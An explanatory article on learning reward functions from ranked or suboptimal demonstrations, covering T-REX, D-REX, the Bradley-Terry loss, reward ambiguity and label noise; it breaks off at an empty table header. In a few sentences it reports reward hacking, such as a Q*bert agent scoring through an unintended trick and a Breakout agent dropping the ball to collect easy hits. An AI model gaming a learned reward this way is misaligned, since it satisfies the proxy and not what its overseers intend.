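# Learning reward functions from ranked or suboptimal demonstrations, and the credit assignment problem for trajectory pairs

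## What does it mean to learn a reward function from ranked demonstrations?

Learning a reward function from ranked demonstrations is a way to teach a computer program a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. People or other programs record attempts at the task, and a person or an automatic rule ranks the recordings by quality. A neural network trains on this ranking until it gives higher total rewards to better recordings. Another program then learns the task by maximizing the total reward the network gives its own attempts. The recordings can all be poor, as long as some are better than others.

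In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for breaking them. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) made twelve recordings of a program that was still learning to play. The best scored 32 points and the average was 14.5. The researchers ranked the recordings from worst to best and masked the score and the number of lives on every frame. They gave a method called T-REX only the masked frames and the ranking, from which it had to infer what counts as playing well.

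### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (in Breakout, the last few frames on the screen), chooses an *action*, such as moving the paddle left, and may receive a *reward*, a number scoring that step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

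A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions, from one run at a task. A trajectory that goes from the start of the task to the end is a *whole episode*, and any unbroken stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, and the sum over a segment is a *partial return*. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the plain sum is enough for what follows. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone gives the learner as evidence of what they want, whether or not the attempt went well.

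A *reward model* is a learned function that can stand in for the true reward when that reward is unavailable, as the masked score was. T-REX's reward model takes four consecutive frames and outputs a single number.

### Why imitation stops at the demonstrator's level

The obvious thing to do with a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning treats every state in the recordings, together with the action that the demonstrator took there, as a training example. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi$ to make those actions as probable as possible:

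$$\theta_{BC} = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an action was a good one. A missed ball and a well-placed return count alike, and the clone picks up both habits. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect a cloned policy to do only about as well as the average of what it copied.

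A clone can also do worse than the demonstrator. The training data cover only the states that the demonstrator visited, and a small error soon takes the clone outside them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leaves the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered. The survey does not dismiss cloning for this reason, since learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that competing reinforcement-learning methods could not.

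The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward function. This has an advantage over behavioural cloning because a reward function also gives values to states that the demonstrator never reached. But the usual algorithms look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour, including any mistakes, is optimal or close to it.

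Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of state features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with features such as bricks broken and balls lost. The expected return of a policy is then $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$, where $\Phi_\pi$ lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out one standard formulation of the learning task, which is finding weights whose optimal policy accumulates the same features as the expert. If the totals match, the two policies have the same expected return under any weights, including the true ones, so a learner that succeeds perfectly at this task does no better than the demonstrator.

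Syed and Schapire proved that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if it knows in advance whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, but someone has to design the features and supply that information. Maximum-entropy methods, which choose the most random policy that still fits the data, can tolerate occasional mistakes in the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues argue that these methods are still limited by the demonstrator's performance.

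Their own comparisons support the argument, though unevenly. On three simulated walking robots, a version of cloning that uses only observations and GAIL, an inverse reinforcement learning method, usually failed to beat the average demonstration. On eight Atari games, the cloning method scored below the average demonstration every time (13 points on Breakout), and GAIL beat it in one game. GAIL's Atari results are weak evidence that the quality of the demonstrations limits performance, because earlier work had found that similar methods fail on Atari even with nearly optimal demonstrations.

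### What one strict ranking rules out

Another difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning, central to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that too many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero in every state. Every policy then has a return of zero, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal whatever the demonstrator did. This reward fits a paddle that never moves in Breakout as well as it fits a perfect game. Ng and Russell proposed preferring, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its alternatives.

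A ranking rules out the all-zero reward. If recording B is ranked strictly better than recording A, the learned reward must give B a higher return than A, but the all-zero reward gives both a return of zero. Any other constant reward also fails if the two recordings are equally long.

Each further ranked pair rules out more reward functions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, preferring B to A means that $w \cdot (\Phi_B - \Phi_A) > 0$, where $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the feature totals of the two recordings. This inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and eliminates one side. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that random inequalities of this kind shrink the remaining space exponentially. Removing $x$ per cent of the space takes $\log_2(1/(1-x/100))$ of them, so about seven are enough for 99 per cent. They note that nobody can sample such random inequalities from the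 true reward in practice, so seven is an idealised figure.

Rankings provide information about bad behaviour as well as good. Brown, Goo and Niekum show that a reward function can make the expert's policy optimal while giving a mediocre policy and a terrible one the same value. Ranking the expert's trajectory above the mediocre one, and the mediocre one above the terrible one, breaks that tie.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, object that the existing theory of ranked demonstrations guarantees only improvement on the demonstrator, which is weaker than recovering the rewards that make the best policy optimal. Their own method relies on a stated limit to how bad each demonstrator is. They construct datasets on which the error bound for this method becomes arbitrarily small while a ranking-based learner keeps a fixed error.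 They also point out that rankings cannot handle demonstrators of equal skill who are good at different parts of the task, because there is no strict order among them to learn from.

### From ranked robots to deep reward models

Researchers first turned to judgments of finished attempts for tasks that a human can assess but not perform. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had swarms of small robots in mind. Their robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used a return estimated from the rankings to build its next policy. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), added active learning to reduce the expert's work. Other groups asked experts for scores. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016) let an expert score trajectories after the event, so their method could use existing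 logs from deployed systems. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, also had the expert judge trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. Researchers learned from failed attempts too. Grollman and Billard did so in 2011, though someone had to sort the failures by hand into overshoots and undershoots. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues steered a policy towards the features of successful demonstrations and away from those of failed ones.

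Most of this work relied on simple reward functions, often linear in a set of features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used deep neural networks instead. People with no special expertise compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, while the agent was still training. The agent learned most of the Atari and simulated-robot tasks in the study from between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time. T-REX keeps the same loss function, but its demonstrations are recorded and ranked before training starts, so nobody has to compare clips during training.

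### The Bradley-Terry loss

The loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat r(s)$ for the reward model's number at state $s$, and $\hat J$ for the predicted return, the sum of those numbers along a trajectory. The model turns two predicted returns into a probability that B is the better trajectory:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp \hat J(B)}{\exp \hat J(A) + \exp \hat J(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat J(B) - \hat J(A)]\right)}$$

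The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all the pairs in which B ranks above A:

$$L = -\sum_{A \prec B} \log P(B \succ A)$$

Twelve recordings in strict order give 66 such pairs.

Suppose the reward model currently predicts a return of 3 for B and 2 for A. The difference is 1, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ and the loss on the pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the predictions are swapped, the probability drops to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313. The all-zero reward gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693 on every pair, which is a higher loss than that of any reward model that orders every pair correctly.

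Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the answer is, the researchers also assume a 10 per cent chance that a judge picks at random. In the worked pair, this lowers the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.708.

### The label is on the episode, the reward is on the step

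Training changes the reward model in proportion to the gradient of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. The predicted return is a plain sum, so a small increase in the reward at any one step of B raises $\hat J(B)$ by the same small amount, wherever in the episode the step lies. For every step $t$ of the better and the worse trajectory, therefore,

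$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^B)} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^A)} = +(1-P)$$

with $P$ short for $P(B \succ A)$. In the worked pair, $1-P$ is 0.269. Every frame of the better recording gets an upward push of 0.269 on its predicted reward, including the frames in which the player let the ball go past. Every frame of the worse recording gets an equal push downwards, including those that show its best shot.

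A reward model can learn to tell good frames from bad ones because a single network scores all the frames in all the recordings. If a frame appears equally often in the better and the worse recordings of the pairs, the changes to its score cancel. If it appears mainly in better recordings, its score rises over many pairs, and so do the scores of frames that look similar. Akrour and colleagues used a very simple form of this mechanism to train robots. Their program summarized each policy by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of its sensor-and-motor states, then fitted one weight per state so that the weighted sums agreed with the expert's ranking. The expert judged only complete runs, yet the fitted weights gave a value to each state. Those values were relative to the policies the expert had seen so far, so a state could look highly beneficial early in training and lose its weight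 later.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps of an episode were responsible for its result, and a step's share of the result is its *step credit*. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem back to 1961 and illustrate it with a tiny maze in which the agent makes several choices but only the first determines whether it reaches the goal. The later choices appear in every successful run but deserve none of the credit. Delayed and noisy feedback adds to the difficulty by making a lucky result hard to distinguish from a skilful one. The same problem now arises in training language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes how one verdict at the end of a task has to cover all the words, reasoning steps and calls to outside tools that led up to it.

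In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given, and the agent has to connect the points it gets for breaking a brick with a paddle movement many frames earlier. In learning from ranked demonstrations, the reward itself must also be learned. The reward model might assign high reward to the brick breaking, to the paddle meeting the ball, or to some pattern on the screen that is just more common in longer games. Any of these could put the twelve recordings in the right order, and the loss depends only on the order. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that such feedback is sparse, with one judgement for a whole trajectory, whereas cloning has an example for every state and action. T-REX gets more training data from its few rankings by training mostly on segments, which inherit the label of the episode they come from, sometimes wrongly. Either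 way, the label applies to the whole episode, but the reward model has to produce a number for each step, and the agent will then maximise those numbers.

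## How can a learner do better than the demonstrations it was given?

A learner can do better than its demonstrations if it finds what separates the good ones from the bad ones and takes that difference further than any demonstrator did. Suppose three Breakout recordings show 2, 5 and 9 broken bricks, and a judge ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward of one point per brick fits the ranking and keeps increasing past nine bricks, so an agent that maximises it will try to clear the whole wall. Learning a reward whose optimisation gives better behaviour than any demonstration is called *extrapolation*. It fails when the reward fits the ranked recordings but is inaccurate for play better than any of them.

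### T-REX step by step

Brown and colleagues made the twelve recordings for each Atari game in T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) by training an agent on the real game score and saving copies of its policy as it improved. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ranked the resulting full episodes by score. In most games they saved a policy every 50 training updates. They saved policies more often for Seaquest because PPO learned it quickly, and started at update 3,100 for Enduro because the agent had scored nothing for the first 3,000.

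The reward model is a small image network with four convolutional layers and one layer of 64 units. It does not use the demonstrator's actions, so video demonstrations are enough.

T-REX trains its reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,000 pairs per game, nearly always pairs of segments cut from the episodes. This is ordinary classification, in which the network predicts which of two segments came from the better episode. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods typically have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward estimate. T-REX solves only one, after the reward network is trained, when a new PPO agent plays 50 million frames with the network's output in place of the game score. The researchers trained three agents per game, tested each on the real score over 30 trials, and reported the best agent's average.

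| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures are for the best of three agents, which inflates them slightly, but hardly enough to explain a sevenfold gain on Breakout. Beating a weak demonstrator does not necessarily mean playing well. The Pong agent still lost on average, and most of the Q*bert score came from a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

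In earlier work, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training, and their demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. Of the seven games both methods were tested on, T-REX scored higher in three (Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest) and lower in four. But the earlier method beat its own best demonstration in only three of nine games.

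Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of human novices, ranked by score. It beat the best human recording in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,000 against the human's 4,210. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best human score in Ms Pacman. Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals at once.

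### Running robots, and the failure on Ant

The other experiments used three simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as they can without falling. The demonstrations again came from a PPO agent part-way through training. In stage 1, T-REX received only the worst 9 or 12 runs, and later stages added better ones. The agent's reward also included the simulator's usual penalty for large joint forces, which does not produce forward movement by itself. The table gives the distance travelled.

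| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Ant stage 2 is the one clear failure, and even cloning did better there, at 26.6. The policies learned in the two Ant stages were about equally poor, but the stage 1 policy still beat the best demonstration, which had barely moved. By stage 2 the demonstrator had learned to walk.

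Brown and colleagues tested the learned rewards by predicting returns for runs much better than any demonstration. The predictions followed the true returns closely on HalfCheetah, Hopper and five of the Atari games, and less closely on Ant. In Space Invaders, the frames with the highest predicted reward show every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. The learned policy can still keep the style of the demonstrations. In the stage 1 HalfCheetah demonstrations the robot crawls, and under the T-REX policy it also crawls, but faster.

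### What the best demonstration leaves out

Worse demonstrations are useful even when the best one is available, because a good demonstration contains no information about the options that a good player avoids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) gives a minimal example with one decision and three actions, each leading to a different final state. Action *a* is the best, and *b* is worse than *c* by an arbitrarily large margin. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for *a*, 0 for *c* and −100 for *b*. The expert always chooses *a*, so a learned reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for both others fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, even though *b* is far worse than *c*. Further recordings of the expert would not correct this, because the expert never takes *b* or *c*. Ranking a run through *c* above a run through *b* gives the learner the missing information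 that *c* is better.

Brown, Goo and Niekum adapted this example as Proposition 1 of their paper on D-REX, a version of T-REX that produces its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy. They point out that the mistake does no harm until the environment changes. If *a* starts leading to the same state as *b*, the learned reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to avoid losing 100.

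Castro and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room of 16 by 16 squares, where even rows were better than odd ones but the optimal policy did not reveal this. Their learner received four policies in ranked order and looked for the reward that best separated the ranks. It recovered the preference for even rows, and its policies did at least 20 per cent better than those of a standard method that used only the expert. This is thin evidence, and Castro posted the paper unrevised, eight years after a conference rejected it, with a warning that it was not fit for review in that form.

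### Rankings as half-spaces

Each ranked pair eliminates the feature weights on one side of a boundary through zero, leaving a *half-space*. The weights that satisfy every pair lie where these half-spaces overlap. Brown, Goo and Niekum define *reward ambiguity* as the volume of this overlap, with the weights limited to length 1 so that the volume is finite.

Take four recordings of equal length and two features, bricks broken and balls lost:

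| Recording | Bricks broken | Balls lost |
|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 10 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 1 |
| D (best) | 30 | 3 |

The possible weights on bricks and lost balls fill a disk. B beats A with ten more bricks and the same number of lost balls, so the weight on bricks must be positive, which rules out half the disk. C beats B by losing fewer balls, so the weight on lost balls must be negative, which leaves a quarter of the disk. D beats C with ten more bricks and two more lost balls, so ten bricks must count for more than two lost balls, which removes about an eighth of that quarter.

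Proposition 2 in the D-REX paper compares the ambiguity left by two idealised kinds of evidence. Knowing that one policy is optimal gives one half-space for each alternative it is compared with. A complete ranking of all policies gives the same half-spaces, plus those that order the alternatives among themselves. Extra constraints cannot enlarge the overlap, so the complete ranking never leaves more ambiguity. The proposition does not cover twelve poor recordings, which are neither a complete ranking nor a demonstration of the optimum.

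Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to limited data. They proved that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than unlimited optimal demonstrations, unless the demonstrations already determine the order of all the worse runs. With little data, demonstrations leave less ambiguity, because an optimal demonstration shows that the action chosen at each state it passes through is at least as good as every alternative. Each of these facts limits the reward weights to a half-space, so one demonstration gives many such constraints, while a comparison gives only one. In a small grid world with two features, a single demonstration left only a narrow range of possible weights, and it took about fifteen randomly chosen comparisons to come close to that.

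Only optimal demonstrations have this advantage. If a learner treats a bad Breakout game as optimal, it derives false half-space constraints from every missed ball and may rule out the true reward. But a comparison between two bad games can still be correct.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many comparisons the learner gets. If every possible route through a building crosses the same amount of lava, comparing routes can't show how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues proved more generally that a second environment can rule out rewards that unlimited feedback in the first cannot, as long as its runs differ in some combination of features that was the same in every run of the first.

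### Do seven comparisons really remove 99 per cent?

The estimate of about seven random half-spaces, a corollary in the D-REX paper, depends on an approximation. A boundary through zero always halves the full set of weights, but Brown, Goo and Niekum assume that each later boundary also halves the weights that remain.

In the Breakout example, the third constraint removed an eighth. The four recordings form six pairs, but the other three pairs removed nothing because the first three already imply them. If D beats C and C beats B, any reward consistent with those results also ranks D above B. In any strict ranking of whole episodes, the pairs of neighbours imply all the others, so with twelve recordings, 11 of the 66 pairs imply the other 55.

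Even without such redundancy, pairs chosen in advance cannot, on average, keep halving the set of possible weights for long when there are few features. With two features, $k$ boundary lines through the centre cut the disk into at most $2k$ wedges, and the true weights lie in one of them. If the true weights are equally likely to be anywhere in the disk and the lines do not depend on them, that wedge covers on average at least $1/(2k)$ of the disk. Seven pairs therefore leave at least 7 per cent of the disk on average, and reaching 1 per cent takes at least fifty pairs. A teacher could keep halving the remaining wedge by choosing each new pair to split it down the middle.

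More features allow more halvings. Brown, Goo and Niekum allow the features to be the activations inside a neural network, and T-REX's Atari network has 64 units in the layer before its output, so seven halvings are possible in principle. Whether they happen depends on how varied the recordings are, and a single player improving over time probably changes in only a few ways at once. Larian and colleagues saw a similar lack of variety in a grid world with lava, where random pairs of runs rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. Many comparisons therefore carried no information about the most important part of the reward.

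### When improvement is guaranteed

Less ambiguity is useful only if the resulting policy is better. Theorem 1 in the D-REX paper gives a condition under which the learned policy $\hat\pi$ must beat the average demonstration. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the expected return of the best possible policy and $J(D)$ the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward and with a discount factor $\gamma$. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Improvement is certain if

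$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the learned policy.

The right-hand side bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The difference in the features the two policies accumulate adds at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ to the shortfall, and the rest comes from errors in the reward. At worst, the learned reward is too low by $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ at every step of the best policy and too high by the same amount at every step of the learned one, hence the factor of 2. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ sums these errors over the discounted steps. If the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than this bound, the learned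 policy must outperform them.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. The last term is then $0.02/0.01 = 2$. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and the demonstrations' return has to be more than 2 below the best policy's even when $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. With an error of 0.1 the gap must exceed 20, and with an error of 0.5 it must exceed 100, which is impossible.

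The guarantee is therefore strongest for bad demonstrators. This fits the Ant results, where the same mediocre level of skill was better than the demonstrations in stage 1 but worse than those in stage 2. However, nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, and it can be far too strict. For example, adding 0.5 to the reward in every state of an endless task leaves the best policy unchanged but adds 100 to the right-hand side. Rankings do not appear in the theorem, and they help only by making the learned reward more accurate.

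### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the reward

All this assumes that the labels reflect what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is. For example, a Breakout player who keeps missing the ball could be a clumsy player who wants to win or a skilled player who wants to lose.

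More observation does not help, since the result holds even for an observer who knows the person's policy completely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed policy. Another is that the person values each action they take for its own sake. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with both the reward and the planner reversed. They conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply.

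Rankings can rule out some reward functions that fit the demonstrations alone. If a judge ranks a game with more bricks broken above one with fewer, the reversed reward no longer fits, and neither does a reward that is zero everywhere. But ranking is also behaviour, and a judge who preferred losing and reported every preference backwards would produce the same list. The Bradley-Terry loss excludes this possibility by assuming that the judge usually picks the recording with the higher return. Learning from rankings therefore requires a good judge instead of a good player. This is often easier to believe, since many people can recognise a good game that they could not play.

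### Stating how bad each demonstrator is

Kim and colleagues add the assumption that someone has stated, for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. The learner rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would fall short by more than its limit. The remaining rewards form the *feasible reward set*, which can only shrink as demonstrators are added. Kim and colleagues also prove that this set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that the demonstrators' weaknesses rule out every seriously wrong reward.

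One experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the gap between the truly best policy and the optimal one fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy learner, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the learner kept rewarding what most demonstrators did. An experiment with a language model gave a similar result on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. The learned scores favoured a fully correct answer over a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, against 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method.

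Rankings would have been little use in the portal grid, where the demonstrators were all equally good. But a judge can rank two recordings without knowing what perfect play looks like, whereas a limit on a demonstrator's shortfall is measured against perfect play. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune.

Their example of a ranking-based learner going wrong is less damaging than it first appears. It involves one decision with three actions: a perfect demonstrator always takes the first, two middling ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the better demonstrators above the bad one. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. If the middling demonstrators take the first action 1 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is 1.69 when all the reward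 is on the first action and 1.33 when it is all on the second. The learner therefore wrongly assigns the reward to the second action.

The feasible-set method avoids the error, but it also receives the information that the first demonstrator is perfect. The three comparisons also omit two pairs that a full ranking would include, the perfect demonstrator against each of the middling ones. Adding them raises the losses to 2.32 for the first action and 3.94 for the second, and the same learner then finds the correct reward.

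## Who or what ranks the demonstrations after they are made?

The ranking can come from a game score, people, a clock, a record of how much noise was added to the controls, or another neural network. All of these work on finished recordings, so several judges can label the same recordings, and a researcher who distrusts the labels can collect new labels without recording anything again. The drawback is that nobody labels behaviour missing from the recordings. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by asking for comparisons throughout training, so annotators also saw the agent's new behaviour.

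### A hidden true score

In most experiments, including the main ones with T-REX, researchers rank demonstrations by the true reward and hide that reward from the learner. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human annotator in most of their runs with a program that compared short clips by game score. This helps researchers diagnose failures, because if an agent plays badly after training on perfect labels, they can rule out labeling errors as the cause. It makes little sense outside research, since anyone who has the score can train on it directly.

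Even perfect labels contain less information than the score. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100, and a reward model can learn the difference only if it is also trained on clips with scores in between. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the program has to label them equal.

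People's judgements of good play can also differ from the score. The human annotators in the same study penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Human labels gave better results than the score only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

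### A crowd ranks the T-REX recordings

Brown and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rank their Atari recordings. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two of the game's twelve recordings side by side, and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six labels per pair and trained on the most common one. They dropped a pair if the vote tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

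| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |

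With crowd labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Hero fails with the true ranking too, so the crowd labels cost T-REX only Enduro and Pong. (The main text of the paper gives the accuracy as 63 to 88 per cent, which leaves out Enduro.)

Label accuracy is a poor predictor of the agent's performance. About 20 of 54 pairs were wrong for Beam Rider and about 24 of 58 for Enduro, yet the Beam Rider agent scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration and the Enduro agent scored zero. Which pairs are wrong may matter, since confusing the two best demonstrations should do less harm than confusing the best with the worst. The study does not report which pairs were mislabeled.

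Voting removes mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Six independent workers who were each right 70 per cent of the time would produce labels that were 91 per cent correct after ties were dropped. To produce Enduro's 58.6 per cent, independent workers would each be right only about 53 per cent of the time, and they would split three against three on about 20 of the 66 pairs. Only 8 pairs dropped out. "Not Sure" votes break some ties, but probably too few to explain the difference, so the workers seem to have agreed on some wrong answers.

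Brown and colleagues treat these figures as a worst case, because the workers had not made the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random. The contractors who labelled clips for Ibarz and colleagues were wrong only 5 to 10 per cent of the time. In tests, artificial errors at those rates did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Swapped ranks and time stamps

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of wrong ranks directly. They sorted the worst Hopper demonstrations by true return, swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list, and counted the share of all pairs left in the wrong order. They trained nine times at each noise level. T-REX tolerated up to about 15 per cent wrong pairs, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine demonstrations make. Swapping neighbours is a mild kind of damage because it mostly affects demonstrations of similar quality. Seven of the eight crowd-labelled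 games had more than 15 per cent wrong pairs, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in four of those seven, so 15 per cent is not a general limit in either direction.

If the demonstrator is learning, later attempts are probably better, so time stamps can replace the ranking. Brown and colleagues tried this on the three simulated robots. Time order led to a faster robot than the true ranking in four of the eight combinations of robot and stage, and a slower one in the other four. For example, the robot reached 154.7 with time order and 143.4 with the true ranking in the third HalfCheetah stage, but 11.2 and 15.8 in the third Hopper stage. T-REX with time stamps beat the best demonstration in every combination except the second Ant stage, where T-REX with the true ranking also failed to beat it.

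This test favours the method because the demonstrator was a reinforcement-learning algorithm that kept improving, whereas a person who practises also gets tired, experiments and has bad days. The researchers had also used the true returns to choose which attempts went into each stage, so these hidden returns still had some influence on the data.

### Ranking by noise: D-REX

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) can start from a single recording, because it makes the worse ones itself. Brown, Goo and Niekum describe four steps:

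1. Clone the demonstrator's policy from the recorded states and actions.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own choice otherwise.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more, and leave runs with equal noise uncompared.
4. Train a reward model on this ranking as in T-REX, and train a new agent on the reward.

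The ranking is right on average if the clone is better than random play and noise makes it worse. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$ in every state. When there are many possible actions, a random one is almost always wrong, so the chance of a wrong action at each step is

$$p_\epsilon = 1 - \beta(1-\epsilon)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6, the clone errs at 40 per cent of steps without noise, 70 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and every step at $\epsilon = 1$. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but in a real task one mistake leads to others, which usually makes noise more damaging. When Brown, Goo and Niekum measured the returns of noisy clones, the average fell almost steadily as noise increased.

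They started from one demonstration for each robot and ten for each Atari game. For each task they generated 100 noisy runs, with five runs at each of 20 noise levels for the robots and 20 runs at each of five levels for the games. The table gives the best of three agents, as for T-REX. The last column is a control that gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | 1 per step |
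|---|---|---|---|---|---|
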